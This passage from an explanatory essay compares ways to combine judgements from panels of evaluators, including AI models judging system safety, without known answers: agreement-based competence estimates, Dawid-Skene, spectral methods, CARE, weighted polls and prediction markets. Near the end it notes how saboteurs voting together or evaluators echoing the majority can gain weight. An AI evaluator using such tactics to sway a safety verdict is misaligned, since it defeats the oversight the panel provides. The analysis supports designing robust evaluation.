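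Adding peer prediction may not help if the organiser can check some items. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares mechanisms that combine peer prediction and checking with a simpler one that ignores the other evaluators' reports and pays by score only on checked items. With enough checks, the simpler mechanism makes honesty each evaluator's best choice whatever the others do. For every general-purpose peer-prediction mechanism considered, the combination needed at least as many checks to make honesty the equilibrium that is best for everyone. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) proposes rating each peer-prediction mechanism by the share of items an organiser would have to check to do equally well. A mechanism rated 0.1 does as well as checking a tenth of the items.

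Peer prediction is most useful where answers can't be checked, but nobody can measure how well it works in those cases. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on tasks with known answers. An organiser who does this has to assume that an expert that performs well on those tasks will also perform well when asked what an agent would do unobserved.

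## Estimating reliability from the votes, and other alternatives

Peer prediction pays evaluators for how well their reports predict one another. An organiser can also use patterns of agreement between reports to estimate each evaluator's competence and weight its vote, without paying anyone or knowing any answers. Accurate evaluators agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do. If errors are independent, the organiser can calculate everyone's competence from the rates of agreement over many items.

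### Three evaluators and no answers

Suppose that evaluators i and j err independently and that each is equally reliable whichever answer is true. By the earlier formula, the share of items on which they agree is

aᵢⱼ = qᵢqⱼ + (1 − qᵢ)(1 − qⱼ).

If we write xᵢ for 2qᵢ − 1, this becomes

2aᵢⱼ − 1 = xᵢxⱼ.

Two evaluators give one equation with two unknowns. If they agree on 66% of items, their competences could be 0.9 and 0.7, or both could be 0.78. A third evaluator adds one unknown but two equations, so we can solve for all three competences. Multiplying the equations that contain x₁ and dividing by the one that doesn't gives

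x₁² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1)/(2a₂₃ − 1).

The first three members of the panel of five have competences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. Over many items, evaluators 1 and 2 agree 66% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 58% of the time, and 2 and 3 agree 54% of the time. Then x₁² = 0.32 × 0.16/0.08 = 0.64, so x₁ = 0.8 and evaluator 1's competence is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.7 and 0.6 for evaluators 2 and 3.

The square root could also be negative. Evaluators with competences of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 would agree exactly as often as evaluators with competences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, so the organiser has to assume that the evaluators are mostly better than chance. *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (Bonald and Combes, 2018) requires the average error rate to be below ½ − 1/n for n evaluators. In its example of a panel for which estimation is impossible, one evaluator is infallible and all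 the others guess. Every pair then agrees half the time, so the votes can't be used to identify the infallible one. The panel of five has an average error rate of 0.32, just above the limit of 0.30, but the three-way formula still works for it.

Estimating competence this way takes many more items than a labelled test. With 1,000 unlabelled items and only these three evaluators, the margin of error for evaluator 1 is about 15 percentage points. A test of 100 labelled items has a margin of six points, and matching that would take more than 6,000 unlabelled items. The estimate is imprecise mainly because evaluators 2 and 3 agree only slightly more often than chance, and the formula divides by that small excess.

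Agreement is also misleading when evaluators favour one answer. Two evaluators that call every system safe agree on every item, and the formula would give both a competence of 1.

### Weights from the voting record

In 1983, Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld proposed a simpler method, which treats the majority's answer as correct and counts how often each evaluator agrees with it. On the panel of five, the strongest evaluator agrees with the majority 81% of the time, evaluator 2 75%, and the other three 70% each. The method underestimates the best evaluator and overestimates the weak ones, partly because each evaluator's own vote counts toward the majority. With log-odds weights based on these figures, the panel is right 85.0% of the time, compared with 81.6% for a simple majority and 90.0% for the correct weights.

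The new weights change some of the verdicts, so the organiser can count agreement again using the improved answers. In *Beyond Condorcet*, Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues repeat this until nothing changes, using the probability that each answer is right instead of a firm verdict. They illustrate the procedure with five simulated voters and ten issues.

| Voter's true competence | Issues judged correctly | Agreement with the majority | Final estimate |
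|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 5 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 0.54 | 6 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 0.92 | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.20 | 1 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.92 | 10 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.91 |

The simple majority and a vote weighted by agreement with the majority were each right on six issues, while the repeated procedure was right on all ten. The repeated procedure raised its estimate of the last voter's reliability from 0.60 to 0.91. It also gave the fourth voter, which was often wrong, a negative weight, so that voter's votes counted as evidence for the opposite answer.

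In larger simulations, Baharad and colleagues drew competences at random from 0 to 1, requiring only that a unanimous vote be more likely right than wrong. With 100 issues and a large group, a simple majority was right about 69% of the time and their procedure about 94%. Weighting voters once by their agreement with the majority gave about 90%, so repeating the step added only about four points. These groups suit the procedure unusually well, because nearly half of the voters are worse than chance and, unlike a simple majority, the procedure can reverse their votes.

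Most of the procedure's remaining errors came from runs in which it reversed the true competences, rating reliable voters as unreliable and vice versa, and so got every issue wrong. An organiser who can check even a few answers would notice this.

### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the best-known method of this kind, which is older and more general. It was designed to estimate the errors in patients' records when nobody knew the true entries. The method estimates a separate error rate for each evaluator and each true answer, so it can handle evaluators that favour one answer. It also estimates the base rate. For a yes-or-no question, it works as follows.

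1. For each item, take the share of "yes" votes as a first estimate of the probability t that the answer is "yes".
2. Take the average of t over all items as the base rate ρ.
3. For each evaluator, estimate d, the probability that it votes "yes" when the answer is "yes". This is the sum of t over the items on which it voted "yes", divided by the sum of t over all items. Estimate f, the probability that it votes "yes" when the answer is "no", in the same way, with 1 − t in place of t.
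4. Recalculate each item's t by Bayes' rule. Start from odds of ρ/(1 − ρ), multiply by d/f for every "yes" vote and by (1 − d)/(1 − f) for every "no" vote, then turn the odds back into a probability.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Each round makes the observed votes at least as probable as before under the estimated error rates. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". However, it can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so the result depends on the first estimate, and the majority vote can be a poor choice for that estimate.

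This method gives the organiser a verdict on every item. Unlike the Kelly market, it also gives a probability for each item and gives each vote the log-odds weight that the general rule for false alarms and misses requires.

### A shortcut with the same weights as a Kelly market

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, replace the repeated estimates with a single calculation. They code votes as +1 and −1 and measure the covariance between each pair of evaluators, which is positive when the two tend to deviate from their own averages in the same direction. If errors are independent, the covariance is

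(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1) × 4ρ(1 − ρ),

where π is the average of an evaluator's accuracy on "yes" items and on "no" items. Every covariance is thus a product of one number for each evaluator, apart from a common factor. Standard software can recover those numbers, up to scale, as the leading eigenvector of the matrix of covariances, once it has filled in the diagonal.

The resulting weights are proportional to 2π − 1. For an evaluator that is equally reliable on both answers, 2π − 1 is the linear weight, which is also its Kelly stake at a price of one half. With enough items, the spectral method would therefore give the panel of five the same 89.8% accuracy as the Kelly market, using only the evaluators' votes. Like the market, it gives too little weight to an evaluator that is far better than the rest.

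Rare failures make the calculation harder. If 1% of systems are unsafe, the factor 4ρ(1 − ρ) is 0.04, so the covariances are 4% as large as with an even base rate. The organiser then needs far more items to distinguish them from chance.

Parisi and colleagues simulated 100 classifiers, some of them worse than chance, voting on 600 items. The method ranked the most accurate classifier first in at least 80% of runs and among the top five in over 99%. They also tested 33 machine-learning algorithms on 17 real datasets. On every dataset, starting the Dawid-Skene procedure from the spectral answer did at least as well as starting it from the majority vote, and it avoided some very poor results on datasets where many of the algorithms were barely better than chance.

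### When agreement comes from shared errors

All these methods treat agreement as evidence of accuracy, so copies of one model can do more damage here than in a market. Take the earlier panel with three copies that are right 70% of the time and an unrelated evaluator that is right 80% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and they agree with the better evaluator on 62% of items. Independent evaluators with competences of 1, 1, 1 and 0.62 would produce the same pattern of votes. The methods would therefore estimate that the copies are always right and that the better evaluator is right only 62% of the time. More unlabelled items would only make the organiser more confident in these wrong estimates. The verdict would be right 70% of the time, as in the Kelly market, but the Dawid-Skene probabilities would be close to 0 or 1.

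Parisi and colleagues show that when a small group of saboteurs promotes answers unrelated to the truth, the spectral method ignores them as long as the honest evaluators' values of (2π − 1)² have the larger sum. Three saboteurs that always vote together contribute 3 to their side, while an honest evaluator with a competence of 0.7 contributes 0.16, so at least 19 such evaluators are needed for the method to ignore the saboteurs.

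In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to separate shared errors from accuracy. In their model, judges' scores depend on the true quality of an answer and on hidden confounders, such as a common preference for long answers. They invert the covariance matrix of the judges' scores and split the result into two parts. One part has few nonzero entries and represents direct links between particular judges. The other represents a few hidden factors that influence many judges.

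One version of the method, CARE-SVD, assumes that the strongest hidden factor is quality and weights judges by their connection to it. The other, CARE-Tensor, sorts the judges into three groups whose scores are roughly independent once quality and the confounder are fixed, then uses the three-way products of the groups' scores to solve for the hidden factors. It needs three groups for much the same reason that the earlier derivation needed three evaluators.

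Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 12 benchmarks, using 11 to 20 small judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how often each method was right on the six benchmarks where judges chose between two answers or gave a yes-or-no label.

| Benchmark | Simple majority | Average score | Dawid-Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
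| CivilComments | 69.1% | 69.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-BETTER | 70.1% | 72.6% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-SAFER | 69.8% | 71.7% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 63.4% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 68.3% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

Dawid-Skene beat the simple majority on three benchmarks and lost on the other three, two of them by about 15 points. The results were similarly mixed for Kohli's nine stronger judges, but the differences were smaller. CARE-Tensor beat the majority on all six benchmarks, by 3 to 21 points, but CARE-SVD did worse than the majority on three. An organiser without labels would not know which version to use.

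Averaging the judges' numerical scores requires no estimate of reliability. It beat the majority vote on five of the six, probably because a score, unlike a vote, shows how sure a judge is.

A test with empty answers shows how much shared error the method can remove. Judges saw the correct reference answer and a response consisting only of a token or phrase such as "Thought process:", and had to say whether the response was correct. Majority vote accepted 44% to 67% of these responses, depending on the phrase. CARE-Tensor accepted none for two of the six phrases, but 37% to 50% for the others.

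CARE also assumes that quality is the strongest factor in the judges' scores, which can't be checked from the votes alone. If a shared bias toward long answers affects the scores more than quality does, the strongest factor will be length, and CARE will weight judges by how much they reward it. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice of factor against a small set of items that people have rated.

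Evaluators can also rate one another's competence. Abramowitz and Mattei prove that averaging the weights proposed by several imperfect raters gives exactly the log-odds rule if the geometric mean of their estimated odds is correct for every evaluator. But in the paper's model, raters estimate an evaluator's competence from how often it agrees with them, so every imperfect rater underestimates every evaluator that is better than chance. Averaging cannot remove these errors because they are all in the same direction.

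### Markets and polls among human forecasters

If evaluators state probabilities, the organiser can weight those instead of votes. The largest direct comparison of this approach with betting comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) covers more than 2,400 people who forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. The researchers randomly assigned them to a prediction market or to a poll, in which they stated probabilities alone or in teams.

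Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll's forecasts in both seasons. Team polls became more accurate than the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and recalibrated the combined forecast. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the analysis left out the tournament's elite "superforecasters", so a few exceptional people do not explain the advantage. But team members could share information, so weighting alone may not explain it either.

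A later experiment in the same tournament collected both kinds of forecast from the same people, which removed the difference between the two groups. The Good Judgment Project, which ran the experiment, had 535 volunteers trade in a market and state a probability before each order. The table compares the resulting forecasts on 113 yes-or-no questions. Brier scores run from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

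| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Simple average of stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Only the most recent fifth of them | 0.249 |
| Also weighted by track record | 0.217 |
| Also moved away from one half | 0.210 |

The track-record weights could make the best forecaster count up to 10,000 times as much as the worst. The final step doubled the log-odds of the average to correct the underconfidence that comes from averaging separate pieces of evidence. This turns an average of 0.70 into 0.84.

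The difference between 0.210 and 0.227 could be due to chance (p = .15). Averaging the final poll forecast with the price did significantly better than the price alone, so the stated probabilities contained information that the price did not reflect. This is possible because people did not always trade in line with the probabilities they stated. By those probabilities, 16% of their orders would have lost money on average.

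The volunteers in these polls saw the current price and other people's orders when they stated their probabilities, so their answers already included some of the market's information. Their track records came from resolved questions, and the researchers used the previous year's results to choose the size of the other adjustments. A weighted poll therefore needs resolved questions, just as a market does when winnings determine traders' influence. On an evaluation panel, all the verdicts on an item are usually equally recent, so the organiser would gain nothing by discarding old ones.

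### The methods compared

| Method | What it needs | Weights | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Nothing beyond the votes | Equal | A few weak evaluators outvote a strong one |
| Labelled test | Known answers from the same task | Log-odds, Bayesian or linear | New tasks; shared errors |
| Dawid-Skene | Many items, independent errors, evaluators mostly better than chance | Log-odds, separate for each answer | Copies look infallible; a poor start can reverse every verdict |
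| Spectral method | The same as Dawid-Skene | Linear | Copies; rare failures; one outstanding evaluator |
| CARE | Many items and judges; quality as the strongest shared factor, or a few labels | From each judge's link to quality | A shared bias stronger than quality |
| Weighted poll | Stated probabilities and a record on settled questions | Set by the organiser | New evaluators; shared errors |
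| One-shot Kelly market | Self-knowledge; settled bets | Linear | Overconfidence; copies with full budgets |
| Scoring-rule market | Self-knowledge, correct updating from the price, settled bets | Log-odds | One trader that ignores the price; copies that count a signal twice |
| Repeated Kelly market | A long series of settled questions | Wealth | Ignores useful evidence from all but the best forecaster |

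### When a market is unnecessary

An organiser who runs all the models on a panel can combine their judgements without a market or settled bets. They can ask each model for a probability, correct it using whatever labelled items are available, and add up the log-odds, counting the base rate once. For the panel of five, this gives a probability of 0.72, the same as the scoring-rule market's final price, and no single model can erase the others' evidence. If the organiser prefers linear weights because some models may be overconfident, they can calculate the Kelly stakes themselves.

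An organiser who gives useful information to only some of the models also has no need to train a network to place wagers. In a setting like the PubMedQA experiment, the organiser knows which copy of the model received a study and can give its answer more weight.

An organiser can also reward honesty without a market, by paying each evaluator separately under a scoring rule or by using the score to train a model. The market's advantage is that it pays only for what each evaluator adds to the price. Scoring five evaluators separately against a starting forecast of 0.50 could cost up to 3.47b, where b sets the size of the stakes, compared with at most 0.69b in a scoring-rule market. With separate payments, the organiser would also pay for the same evidence several times if some evaluators were copies.

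A market is more useful when the evaluators belong to other people. Suppose a developer invites outside testers to bet on whether its system will pass an independent inspection. Some may have found a flaw by using tools or documents that the developer has never seen. The developer has no track records to weight the testers by, and it can't simply trust their stated confidence. In a market, a tester who has found a flaw can profit by betting that the system will fail, and one who has found nothing can stay out.

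Outside evaluators may also want influence over the verdict. Baharad and colleagues assume that all voters want the group to be right, which gives them no reason to manipulate their weights. An evaluator who doesn't share that interest can gain weight under Dawid-Skene by guessing what the others will say and repeating it. In a market that settles on the inspection's result, an evaluator who repeats a wrong majority loses money.
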